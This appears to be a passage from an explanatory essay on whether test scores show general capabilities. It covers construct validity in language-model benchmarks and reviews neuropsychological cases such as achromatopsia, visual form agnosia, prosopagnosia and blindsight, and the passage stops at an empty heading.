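# Whether success on a specific test shows a general capability that a system can apply and report

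## What does a test score show, and what does it leave open?

Brain damage has left a man known as MS without colour vision. He could still pick the odd one out of three displays when it differed from the others only in the colours that met at a border. Kentridge, Heywood and Cowey found in *Chromatic edges, surfaces and constancies in cerebral achromatopsia* that he lost this ability when they masked the borders.

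MS, who does not see colours, passed a test of telling colours apart. A gap like this matters to teachers, neurologists, AI laboratories and anyone else who tests people or machines, because they all use performance on a few tasks to draw a conclusion about something larger. Usually the conclusion is about a *capability*, an ability that a person or a system can use across a stated range of tasks and conditions. A score records only what happened on one test, but AI researchers often conflate the two. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers who see a model do well on a set of mathematics problems tend to credit it with a general capability for mathematical reasoning.

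### Four claims that a pass may support

When someone reports that a system passed a test, the report may stand for any of these claims:

- The system succeeds on these items.
- It succeeds on the whole family of tasks from which the items come.
- It can use the ability for other purposes.
- It can describe the ability accurately.

A pupil who gets ten out of ten on a long-division worksheet may have memorised the answers from her brother's old copy, in which case she won't be able to solve an eleventh problem. Even if she can divide any number the teacher writes on the board, she may not know how to work out how many 14-seat minibuses are needed to take 364 children on a trip, because nothing in the question tells her to divide. Her neighbour sees that the question calls for division, gets 26, and uses the same skill on recipes and pocket money. When asked how he does it, he recites the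 textbook procedure, but his scrap paper shows that he actually got the answer by subtracting fourteens in batches of ten, ten and six.

A later claim on the list doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A child can also explain long division perfectly without being able to do it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

Several of these gaps have names in psychology and neurology. *Discrimination* means telling two or more stimuli apart, for example by judging them same or different, and *identification* means saying or showing what a stimulus is. Most people can hear that two piano notes differ without being able to name either one. A *dissociation* is good performance on one task together with poor performance on another that seems to need the same ability. The two tasks may turn out to need different abilities, or one may simply be harder. *Transfer* is success on tasks that need the same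 ability but differ from those in the test or training, and the minibus question is a small test of it. A *self-report* is a system's statement about its own abilities, behaviour or internal processing, such as the boy's story about how he divides.

### What a language model is

Most of the AI systems at issue here are language models, programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" gets a high probability and "of" a very low one. To produce a whole answer, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, instead of writing in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Kearns notes that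 the largest models have billions of parameters, and possibly trillions.

Two common ways to get such a model to do a particular job are *fine-tuning* and *prompting*. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes the text that the model is to continue, which may contain instructions or a few worked examples. If a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, it may have learned something new from the extra training, but if it succeeds after a better prompt, the ability must have come from the existing parameters or from the information in the prompt.

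Many current systems also act, for instance by running code or browsing the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the software that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the task. An agent's score measures that combination, and the same model may do better or worse in another harness.

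Developers compare systems using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, a well-known example, contains grade-school math word problems. A model's short answer to each problem counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

### Construct validity

Researchers can't measure mathematical reasoning directly, as they can measure height with a ruler. Social scientists call such a quantity a *construct*, and researchers have to infer it from imperfect indicators. For example, a test question may have confusing wording, or the person who answers it may be tired. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, describes it as how far the score supports a claim about what people want to know. The concept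 has several parts, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another.

*Face validity* asks whether a test looks like a test of the right thing. GSM8K does, because its items look like the mathematics that children do at school. But appearance is weak evidence of what a test measures. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a model also has to get the sums right. They gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not affect the result. Bean and colleagues would let every model answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate, so that no model gains from a better calculator. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math problems, but are more doubtful when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning.

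A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. Bean and colleagues use the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions many developers have adopted as a benchmark. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even if the problems are very hard in other respects, a model's score on them doesn't measure how well it handles larger, more awkward numbers.

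*Convergent validity* requires that different tests of the same construct agree. If the math benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, Kearns argues, a model that scores above average on MATH should also score above average on FrontierMath. Agreement is reassuring because a fault in one question or test is unlikely to recur in all the others, but it does not rule out faults that the tests share.

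Agreement between tests of the same construct is not enough. A test must also correlate less with tests of other constructs, a requirement called *discriminant validity* (unrelated to discrimination between stimuli). Suppose MATH scores followed scores on a geography quiz as closely as they follow FrontierMath. The results would then be evidence of some general facility with benchmarks, and Kearns points out that nobody could use them to argue for a separate mathematical capability. One model's score cannot show either agreement or discriminant validity, because both are patterns across many models and tests.

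The last part, *criterion validity*, is how well the score tracks an outcome outside the test that people accept as the standard. Kearns remarks that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do the mathematics needed to file taxes or price insurance, and not much about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. To check the criterion validity of GSM8K for tax work, researchers might have several models prepare the same returns and count the errors. If the models with the best GSM8K scores made the most errors, the benchmark would be a poor guide to that job, even if it tested school mathematics well. When the outcome lies in the future, researchers call this *predictive validity*.

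Content validity mostly concerns whether a score on these items generalizes to the whole family of tasks, and criterion validity whether it is informative for other purposes. None of the five kinds of validity concerns whether the system can describe what it does, unless the test asks for a description.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the use of language in actual situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with unlimited memory and constant attention. Real speech contains many false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist has to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered.

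One of Chomsky's examples is a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most readers struggle to understand it, although it is grammatical. The students recognised a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and anyone with pencil and paper can check that the clauses fit together. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to memory, because readers have to keep two unfinished clauses in mind while they read a third. People who know the grammar would therefore score poorly on a test that required them to understand such sentences quickly.

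Chomsky also distinguished competence from self-report. Speakers follow rules they cannot state, and what they say about their own knowledge may be mistaken. He holds that a grammar describes what speakers know rather than what they might report, although he accepts their reports as evidence.

Because it is awkward to speak of a language model as having knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without using that term. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Under these definitions, a score can mislead in both directions. For example, a student might do well by cheating, or know the material but do badly because they panic. Millière and Rathkopf object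 that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about success without competence.

The concern that a test can miss a capability rests on experiments in which performance recovers once the experimenter removes an obstacle. Hu and Frank tested in two ways whether models follow English grammar. In one, the prompt numbered the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked the model for the number of the better one. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because the prompt also required the model to judge sentences, which is a separate skill from following the grammar.

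Lampinen revisited a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses of the kind Chomsky discussed. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The amount of computation can also affect whether a model answers a test item correctly. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. One test item was about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because "the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

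Without limits, this line of argument lets a system's defenders blame every failure on an obstacle, so that no result could count against the system. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of the grammar experiment suggests a reasonable restriction: the obstacle must actually lower performance, and it must be independent of the ability being tested. Having to judge sentences in response to a prompt meets both conditions. But if a model can divide only numbers that appeared in its training data, its failures on other numbers can't be blamed on unfamiliarity, because handling unfamiliar numbers is part of being able to divide.

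Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to current language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction explains why people find a sentence harder with each added level of nesting, but that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how a language model handles such sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) does apply the distinction to models, treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The glow-stick result is evidence against rejecting the distinction entirely, because extra computation changed the answer. But that result comes from one unusual design and a common-sense puzzle, so it doesn't answer the point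 about nested clauses. Interpreting a test score requires only a weaker conclusion, which the experiments support well. The same model can pass or fail depending on the conditions, so a claim about its capability has to name them.

A high score, even under fair conditions, does not show how the system reached its answers. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a model that has memorised a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general procedure for addition. Both get full marks on sums in the table, but only the model with the procedure can also solve new ones. Millière and Rathkopf consider it competent for this reason, even if no human adds that way.

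To tell such systems apart, van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence and illustrate them with a test from child psychology. While Maxi is out, someone moves his chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one. The test question is where Maxi will look for it. At the behavioural level, the experimenter scores only the answer. "Blue" is correct, but a model may give it because it keeps track of Maxi's belief, because the test and its answer were in the training data, or because of a superficial cue in the wording. Changing the story, for instance by making the cupboard doors transparent, narrows down the possible explanations.

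At the representational level, researchers check whether they can read from the model's internal activity where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. If they can, the information is present, but the model may not use it. At the mechanistic level, they therefore change the encoded belief from blue to green and see whether the answer changes too. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this evidence the strongest but scarce, because it requires access to the model's parameters and so mostly covers small models and narrow tasks. The developers of the leading models can run such experiments on their own systems, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them, and most of the evidence about what these systems can do is still behavioural.

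## Can people tell things apart without being able to identify them?

Neurologists also have to work mostly from behaviour, and some of their patients pass one test but fail another that seems to require the same ability. Looking for the narrowest ability that would explain both results is safer than assuming the patient has everything the first test was meant to measure. Researchers can then check that explanation by changing the task in a way that would not affect someone with the broader ability.

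### Colour borders without colours

MS, the man who picked out displays by their coloured borders, fell ill in 1970, aged 22, probably with viral encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. The illness destroyed tissue in both halves of his brain, including areas that respond to colour and texture in healthy people. He cannot recognise faces or objects by sight and sees nothing in the left half of his field of view, but his vision is otherwise sharp.

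Chadwick, Heywood and colleagues (2019), in *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour*, gave MS the Farnsworth-Munsell 100 Hue Test to find out whether he had recovered any colour vision. Each box in the test contains equally bright coloured chips with a fixed chip at each end, and the subject arranges the others so that the colour changes gradually from one end to the other. The score counts errors. People of MS's age normally score between 170 and 195, and someone who lays out the chips at random scores about 1200. MS scored 1245 in an early test and 1268 at the age of 67, and guessing would explain both results.

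MS cannot name colours either. Yet Heywood, Cowey and Newcombe found in *Chromatic discrimination in a cortically colour blind observer* (1991) that he could choose the odd colour from a set of patches if the patches touched. He did it by looking for the edge that forms where two different colours meet, such as red and green, even if both are equally bright. When the experimenters put a thin grey stripe between the patches, MS either failed completely or did much worse.

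The stripe removed only the line where two colours met, leaving the colour of every patch unchanged. A person with normal colour vision would still see at once which patch was different, and so would someone who saw the colours but had forgotten their names. Because MS's success depended on the line between colours, it was evidence that he could detect edges between colours, but not that he could see the colours themselves.

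He sees such edges consciously. Chadwick and colleagues explain that a patient with this kind of colour blindness may easily see a figure that differs from its background only in colour, but be unable to tell the two colours apart. The condition therefore differs from blindsight, in which patients respond to things they report not seeing.

Later experiments showed that MS can do slightly more. Kentridge and colleagues confirmed that he was not relying on accidental differences in brightness, and found that he could also judge the strength of contrast at a border, although less well than other people. They then compared his judgements in simple and more complex displays. In a simple display, the colour anyone sees in a surface depends a good deal on its contrast with whatever is next to it. In a complex scene, this dependence largely disappears for healthy people, probably because the brain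 combines information from many edges to work out the colour of each surface. A lemon therefore looks yellow on both a green plate and a blue one. MS's judgements still followed the contrast at the nearest border in complex displays. Kentridge and colleagues conclude that he can no longer combine edges in this way, and that this loss is closely related to his lack of colour experience. On this account, he registers the contrast at a border but cannot work out the colour of the surface on either side.

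An experiment with tea shows another way MS can tell things apart without knowing what they are. Chadwick and colleagues showed him photographs of glasses of milky tea, three at a time, and asked him to rank them by milkiness or by strength. A perfect ranking scored 1, an exactly reversed one scored −1, and guessing would average about zero. Healthy people averaged close to 1 on both tasks. MS averaged 0.26 for milkiness, which was poor but better than chance. For strength he averaged −0.53, so he must have been able to tell the glasses apart, because guessing would not get the order wrong so consistently.

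Extensive pilot work had convinced the researchers that he had not misunderstood the instructions. They suggest that he may have ranked the glasses from the wrong end because he had no access to how light or dark something is in absolute terms. His lack of colour vision cannot be the whole explanation, because healthy people ranked black-and-white versions of the photographs well.

### Colours without categories

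Semantic dementia causes a different problem with colour. It gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words and things mean by damaging the front parts of the temporal lobes. Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours*, showed nine patients with the disease four coloured squares at a time and asked them to click on the odd one out. In half of the 36 trials, three squares were identical and the fourth was a slightly different shade. In the other half, all four colours were visibly different, but three belonged to the same category (for example, three greens and a blue).

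Rogers and colleagues matched the two kinds of trial for difficulty by keeping only pairs on which healthy people had done equally well. Twenty healthy people of the patients' age then scored 97% on both kinds. The patients scored 92% when they had to spot a different shade, which was not reliably worse than the healthy group, and 86% on the category trials, which was reliably worse. Of the eight patients who were normal at telling shades apart, four did much worse than healthy people at finding the odd category.

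A score of 86% is far from a total loss of colour categories. A simpler explanation is that healthy people solve the category trials by silently naming the colours, and the patients have forgotten some of the names. To test this, Rogers and colleagues gave the patients a task that doesn't require names. The patients saw one colour for a second and, after a three-second pause, had to find it among three similar ones. They did as well as healthy people when the colour was a pure red, green or blue, and worst with the colours in between, which the healthy people found easiest.

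Twelve patients also tried to name the colours of ten crayons. They rarely made mistakes with red, green, blue, yellow, black and white but had trouble with brown, grey, pink and orange, and one called pink "light red".

Rogers and colleagues doubt that missing words explain all of this, partly because people who lose colour names through other kinds of brain damage do not show the same pattern in the matching task. They think general knowledge normally feeds back into perception and keeps the in-between colours stable. They could not rule out damage to an area that specialises in colour concepts, because they did not have detailed enough brain scans of every patient. Whichever explanation is right, these patients can detect that two colours differ but are less reliable at treating two different colours as the same kind.

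### A hand that knows the width

In 1988 a 34-year-old woman, now known as DF, nearly died in the shower when a badly vented water heater filled the room with carbon monoxide. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes how she came out of her coma unable to recognise objects, or even her husband, by sight. She still saw colours and textures fairly well but could not tell a square block of wood from a rectangular one. Neurologists call this visual form agnosia.

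Some of DF's actions seem to require what she has lost. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, reviews experiments he and others have carried out with her. In the earliest, she faced an upright disc with a slot that the experimenters set at a different angle on each trial. Her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the actual angle. But when they asked her to post a card through the slot, she had no difficulty, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position. Problems with speech can't explain the difference between her reports and her posting, because she also failed when she had to hold the card at the same angle as the slot without posting it.

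DF shows the same gap with blocks that differ in width but have the same surface area, so she cannot use overall size as a clue. When she reaches for a block, she opens her finger and thumb in advance, opening them wider for wider blocks, as other people do. But when she has to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the distance between them is unrelated to the width.

A patient called RV had the opposite problem. RV could easily tell irregular flat objects apart but often picked them up at the wrong points, so that they slipped. DF picked up the same objects at stable points but could not tell them apart. Each patient did well at the task the other failed, so neither task is simply easier for everyone.

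Milner and Goodale explained such cases by distinguishing two visual pathways in the brain. The *ventral stream* runs towards the lower part of the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious perception. The *dorsal stream* runs upwards to the parietal lobe and guides movements. DF has lost an area of the ventral stream essential for recognising shapes, and RV had damage to the parietal lobes.

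However, DF's parietal lobes are also damaged, and when Whitwell, Milner and Goodale combined the results of several studies, they found that her grip followed the width of the blocks slightly less closely than other people's. The difference between her grasping and her estimates was still far greater than in any healthy person.

The limits of her ability also help show what it consists of. When she had to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded on about half of the trials, and her errors were almost always of about 90 degrees. We would expect this if she can line up her hand with a single edge but can't combine two edges into a shape. She would then match the stem of the T to the stem of the hole on some trials and to the crossbar on others, which would leave the T off by a right angle.

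The other limit is that DF has to move straight away. If experimenters show her a block, take it away and ask her two seconds later to reach as if it were still there, how wide she opens her hand is no longer related to the block's width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the block after 30 seconds. DF does open her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, which she remembers from before her accident, so poor memory doesn't explain the failure. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale argue that she can't remember the block's width because she never consciously perceived it. So DF can use the width or main direction of an object in front of her to guide an immediate movement, but it would be an overstatement to say that she can see shapes with her hand.

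### Does DF rely on touch?

That description may overstate what DF could do by sight alone. She could feel a block's width when she picked it up, but she didn't touch the block when she only estimated its width. The psychologist Thomas Schenk argued in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn* (2012) that touch might be making up for her poor vision. When he used a mirror to show her a cylinder where there was none, her fingers closed on air, and the opening of her hand no longer matched the cylinder she saw. She grasped normally when there was a real cylinder in the same place as the reflection.

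Whitwell, Milner and Goodale offer a different explanation. They think reaching for something that isn't there is a kind of pantomime, for which people rely on how wide the object looks, and DF can't do that. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens if she touches something that gives her no information about the object's width.

In *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues therefore put the same 4.8-centimetre cylinder behind the mirror on every trial, while the one DF saw was 3.5, 4.8 or 6 centimetres wide. If she depended on touch, her hand should have stopped adjusting to the cylinder she saw. It still adjusted, and she did as well as healthy women. The visible cylinders differed in overall size as well as width, which may have helped her. But Schenk's cylinders also differed in both, and she failed with those when there was nothing to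 touch.

The researchers also let DF pick up a block immediately after each estimate of its width. Her estimates did not improve, as they should have if lack of touch was the reason they were bad. In an older task, she had looked at a block and reached for an imaginary copy of it 7.5 centimetres to one side, where her fingers met only the table. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* (Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues, 2015) compared her results from that task with those of a new group of healthy people and found that she had adjusted her grip normally.

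Schenk was right that DF fails when her hand meets nothing, but the experiment with the constant cylinder contradicts his explanation. Whitwell and his colleagues have had to add to their own theory the condition that the hand must touch something at the end of the movement. Two of them had proposed that theory, so they were not neutral, but the experiment could easily have gone against them.

Schenk (2006) raises another objection, which these experiments do not address. *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* argues that DF's performance depends on whether a task requires her to locate things relative to her hand or relative to each other. *Sharing the World*, a paper on consciousness, gives an example: DF can judge which of two dots is nearer to her finger, but has trouble judging which is nearer to a cross. Neither task requires her to grasp anything, so her success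 with the first is hard to explain if she has kept only vision for action. If Schenk is right, her spared ability includes some judgements as well as the guidance of movements, but is limited to positions relative to her hand.

### Passing a perception test by moving

DF has sometimes passed tests of perception that she ought to have failed. Milner describes an experiment by Murphy and colleagues in which she had to pick up the square one of two blocks that she could not tell apart in words. She did better than chance, but she often changed direction halfway through the reach. She seems to have noticed how wide her hand had opened and used this to tell whether she was reaching for the wrong block.

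In another study she had to copy a line at the same angle on a separate sheet of paper. She did well, and the experimenters saw that she first traced the line in the air. When they stopped her from doing this, she still did much better than chance, and she later explained that she had imagined tracing it. When she had to draw the copy as soon as she saw the line, the angles were random. A researcher who looked only at the earlier drawings would have concluded that she could see the angle of a line.

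Milner and his colleagues at first attributed these successes to feedback from her movements, real or imagined. In *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination in a patient with visual form agnosia*, Schenk and Milner tested whether that was always the reason. They showed her either a square or a rectangle of the same area and asked her which it was. When she only looked, she was right 49.2% of the time, about what guessing would produce. When she named the shape while reaching for it, she was right 75% of the time. Touch could not have helped, because the researchers counted only trials in which a motor pulled the object away before she reached it.

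She did just as well when she had to answer before she moved, so she wasn't relying on feeling the position of her fingers. With her left hand, she opened her fingers equally wide for both shapes but still named 71% of them correctly, which suggested to the researchers that she wasn't reading the answer from the commands to her hand either. Schenk and Milner conclude that preparing to grasp the object made some information from the dorsal stream available for her answer.

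A further experiment showed that this information was about width rather than shape. The rectangle had been 7.27 centimetres wide and the square only 6.5, so DF could have told them apart by width alone. When the squares and rectangles were the same width, she was at chance again, even while reaching for them. She was also at chance when she pointed at the original shapes instead of grasping them. Pointing, unlike grasping, does not require information about width. Her answers of "square" and "rectangle" had been scored as correct identifications of shape, but she only needed to sense which object was wider to give them.

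### Faces that leave a trace

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, even those of their own family, although they may recognise a person's voice at once. In 1984 the neuropsychologist Russell Bauer tested a patient known as LF with a method borrowed from lie detection. LF looked at a familiar face while he heard five names, one of which was correct, and Bauer measured the electrical conductance of his skin, which rises slightly with arousal. When LF chose among the names himself, he did no better than guessing. But on about 60% of trials his skin responded most strongly to the correct name, whereas chance would give 20%.

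In 1987 de Haan, Young and Newcombe found similar traces in the reaction times of another patient, PH. He had to sort printed names by occupation, for instance into politicians and others, while ignoring a face next to each name. Like healthy people, he took longer if the face belonged to someone from a different group from the name. When the researchers asked him to sort the faces themselves by occupation, he could only guess.

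Researchers call this *covert recognition*, but "recognition" can overstate the results. Seeing a face still activated some stored information about the person. This affected LF's skin responses and slowed PH down, but neither man could use the information to say who the person was. Bauer could identify the correct name from LF's skin responses more often than LF could give it.

### Rules that nobody can state

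People without brain damage can also do things they cannot explain. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked students to memorise strings of consonants that looked random but followed an *artificial grammar*, a set of rules about which letters could follow which. Such a grammar works like a small railway map with a letter on each stretch of track. The permitted strings are the ones spelled out by routes from the first station to the last.

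Reber mentioned the rules only after the students had finished memorising. He then showed them new strings and asked which ones followed the rules. The students were right about 79% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, but they could say very little about the rules.

The students may have learned the grammar without knowing it, but they could have done as well by learning much less. Suppose that S never came first in the strings they memorised, and that X often followed T. A student who has picked up a few such patterns, or who notices that a new string resembles an old one, will accept most of the permitted strings and reject many of the others. She would score well above chance, though not perfectly, without knowing the whole map. Critics of such experiments have argued that students can often report these fragments if asked. If the fragments are all they learned, a student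 who says that she doesn't know the rules is reporting accurately.

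## Do these gaps remain when the two tests are equally demanding?

Judging a string of letters may take less knowledge than stating the rules behind it. The same doubt applies to an experiment on *visual extinction*, a condition that can follow damage towards the back of the right half of the brain. Patients with extinction can describe a single object wherever it appears, but if a doctor holds up two at once, one on each side, they describe only the one on the right.

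In *Information processing of visual stimuli in an 'extinguished' field*, Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga (1979) studied what happens to the object that patients fail to report. They asked patients whether two objects shown at the same time were the same or different. The patients answered accurately even when they did not know what was on the left, and sometimes while denying that anything was there.

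Comparing two objects is easier than naming them, so a correct comparison doesn't show that the brain had identified the left-hand object and only failed to make the result conscious. Suppose there is an apple on the right and a comb on the left. A patient who sees the apple clearly, and notices only that the other object is long and thin, can correctly answer "different". To name the comb, she would also have to rule out pencils, knives and toothbrushes.

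Farah, Monheit and Wallace tested this explanation in 1991. They first degraded the left-hand image for healthy people. Like the patients, these people were good at saying whether the two images matched but bad at naming the degraded one, even though they had no brain damage that could have kept an identified object out of consciousness. The researchers then replaced naming with a choice between two answers that required no more information than the comparison did. The gap disappeared in both the healthy people and the patients.

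### How one feature can look like two abilities

An invented example shows how large such a gap can be. It has eight objects, one for every combination of large or small, round or square, and striped or plain. A viewer sees the right-hand object clearly but makes out only the size of the left-hand one.

If she has to name the left-hand object, she can use its size to narrow the options to four, so she is right 25% of the time. If she instead has to say whether the two objects are the same, which they are on half of the trials, her best strategy is to say "same" whenever the sizes match. She is always right when the objects are the same. When they differ, the left-hand object is one of seven others, four of which have a different size, so she is right 57% of the time. Overall, she is right on 79% of the trials.

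Finally, suppose she has to choose between the correct answer and one of the seven other objects. In four cases out of seven, she can tell from the size which is correct. In the remaining three she guesses and is right half the time, which again gives 79%.

| Task | Correct by pure guessing | Correct when the viewer knows the size |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 12.5% | 25% |
| Same or different | 50% | 79% |
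| Choose between two objects | 50% | 79% |

The gap between the first two tasks remains after correcting for lucky guesses. Knowing only an object's size, the viewer scores 14% of the way from chance to perfect in naming and 57% of the way in comparing. A researcher who saw only those results might wrongly conclude that she can unconsciously identify objects.

In 1992, Berti and colleagues gave a patient with extinction a harder comparison. The patient could judge whether two pictures showed the same kind of object even when the pictures were of different examples or taken from different angles, so matching the outlines was not enough. This is further evidence that a good deal of information about the unreported object survives, including some about what kind of object it is. But partial information is useful in this task too. For example, something long and thin is unlikely to be an apple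 from any angle.

Some gaps remain even when both tests require the same information. DF's grasping and her estimates both required the width of the same block, but only her grasping was accurate.

### Blindsight and the response criterion

A person may also want more information before answering in one task than in another, even when both tasks require the same information. This possibility is central to a long dispute about *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

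GY, the most studied patient, lost nearly all of this area in the left half of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, reports that GY describes himself as having no vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet he does well on *forced-choice* tests, in which the subject must pick one of the offered answers, even if only by guessing. In some conditions he is right almost every time about which way something in his blind field is moving.

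When someone asks GY whether he saw anything, he has to decide what counts as seeing. The amount of evidence a person requires before saying "yes, it is there" is called the *response criterion*. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (Wiens, 2008) gives the example of people asked whether they are aware of a face. Some say yes only if they can see all the features clearly, while others say yes as soon as they see two eyes. Two people may therefore have the same experience and give different reports.

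*Signal detection theory* separates this willingness to say yes from *sensitivity*, or how well a person can tell a target from no target. The theory assumes that an observer's internal response varies at random, so an empty screen can sometimes produce a strong response and a faint target can produce a weak one. Suppose the response to an empty screen averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a target raises the average to 1 without changing the spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 1 here.

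In a forced choice between two moments, only one of which contains the target, the observer picks the moment with the stronger response. The response to the target is higher by 1 on average, but both responses vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The observer therefore picks the correct moment 76% of the time.

The same observer could instead be shown one moment at a time and asked whether there was a target. If she says yes only when the response is above 2, she will say yes to 16% of the targets and about 2% of the empty screens. With the same eyesight but a criterion of 0.5, halfway between the averages, she would say yes to 69% of the targets and 31% of the empty screens.

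Campion, Latto and Smith used this reasoning in 1983 to argue that blindsight might be just poor vision combined with a strict criterion. In that case, GY would resemble a healthy person who says she can't read a distant sign but guesses half the letters correctly.

### Measuring GY without the criterion

Azzopardi and Cowey tested this objection in 1997 by measuring GY's sensitivity to the same targets in yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks. Researchers can measure sensitivity by collecting several levels of response instead of just yes or no, and comparing correct detections with false alarms at each level. Signal detection theory predicts that the forced-choice value will still be higher by a factor of √2, because the observer has two moments to compare.

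For targets that did not move, GY's advantage in the forced choice was greater than this factor can explain, whereas healthy people's was not. So some of the information that helped him choose between two moments seemed to be unavailable when he had to say whether a target was there.

*Blindsight and visual awareness* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1998) compared still and moving targets. As Phillips points out, GY's criterion was extremely strict (about two standard deviations from neutral) when he had to say yes or no, but close to neutral in the forced choice. With moving targets, his sensitivity in the two tasks agreed with the theory, so the strict criterion was enough to explain why he denied seeing what he could detect. Campion and his colleagues were right about the moving targets, but the still ones needed another explanation.

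Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same extra advantage in two macaques that had damage to the primary visual cortex on one side and answered with eye movements. This makes it less likely that GY's result was peculiar to him. The advantage disappeared when the researchers showed the monkeys faint targets on the unaffected side, so it is also less likely that any barely visible target would produce it. Because monkeys can't describe their experience, the experiment is evidence about their sensitivity but provides little evidence about what they saw.

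### Offering more answers than yes and no

Researchers can also check a patient's denials by letting her report faint experiences. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) did this with GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right part of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. They flashed a triangle, a circle or a square and asked her which it was and whether she had seen it.

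GR reported seeing 7 of the 33 figures shown in her blind area, and she identified 6 of those 7 correctly. She also correctly identified 12 of the 26 she reported not seeing. The researchers found no reliable connection between her reports and her accuracy, and concluded that she had blindsight.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a four-point scale: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". Now the clearer GR said her experience was, the more often she was right, in both the blind and the healthy areas. When the researchers counted only "clear image" as seeing, the results looked much like those from the yes/no experiment. They infer that GR had set her criterion too high when she could answer only yes or no.

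The numbers are too small to give much confidence in either half of this story. Someone guessing among three figures would get about 9 out of 26 right on average, and would get 12 or more about one time in eight, so GR's first experiment was weak evidence of blindsight. The figures also appeared in 11 places and for three different lengths of time, so the unseen ones may simply have been those that appeared briefly in the worst places.

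Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, make this criticism and tried to avoid the problem when they tested SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost her entire left primary visual cortex to a stroke. They kept the position and duration of the stimuli constant and ran 320 trials for each of five features: a pattern's orientation, colour and contrast, and two kinds of movement. SL first chose between two answers, such as red and green, and then said whether she had seen the feature or guessed.

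She said she had guessed on most trials, but she was right more often than chance for four of the five features. Her accuracy on these guesses ranged from 55% for moving bars to 61% for contrast. In a second experiment, which used a four-point scale, she was never reliably above chance when she reported no experience. She was above chance only for contrast, where she was right on 66% of the trials with a "brief glimpse" and 77% of those with an "almost clear" experience. She reported at least some experience on 65% of trials, compared with 11% when she had to say "seen" or "guessed".

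Mazzi and colleagues conclude that SL had faint conscious vision and had been reluctant to call it seeing. That fits the contrast results but not the colour results. If the new scale had only moved trials from "guessed" to "brief glimpse", her overall accuracy should have stayed the same. It fell from about 60% to about 51%, so her ability to tell the colours apart disappeared in the second experiment. Her success with contrast did depend on having some experience, but fewer than 1% of trials with the easily distinguishable greys were ones where she reported no experience, too few to test whether she could have told the greys apart without it.

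### Is blindsight a faint kind of sight?

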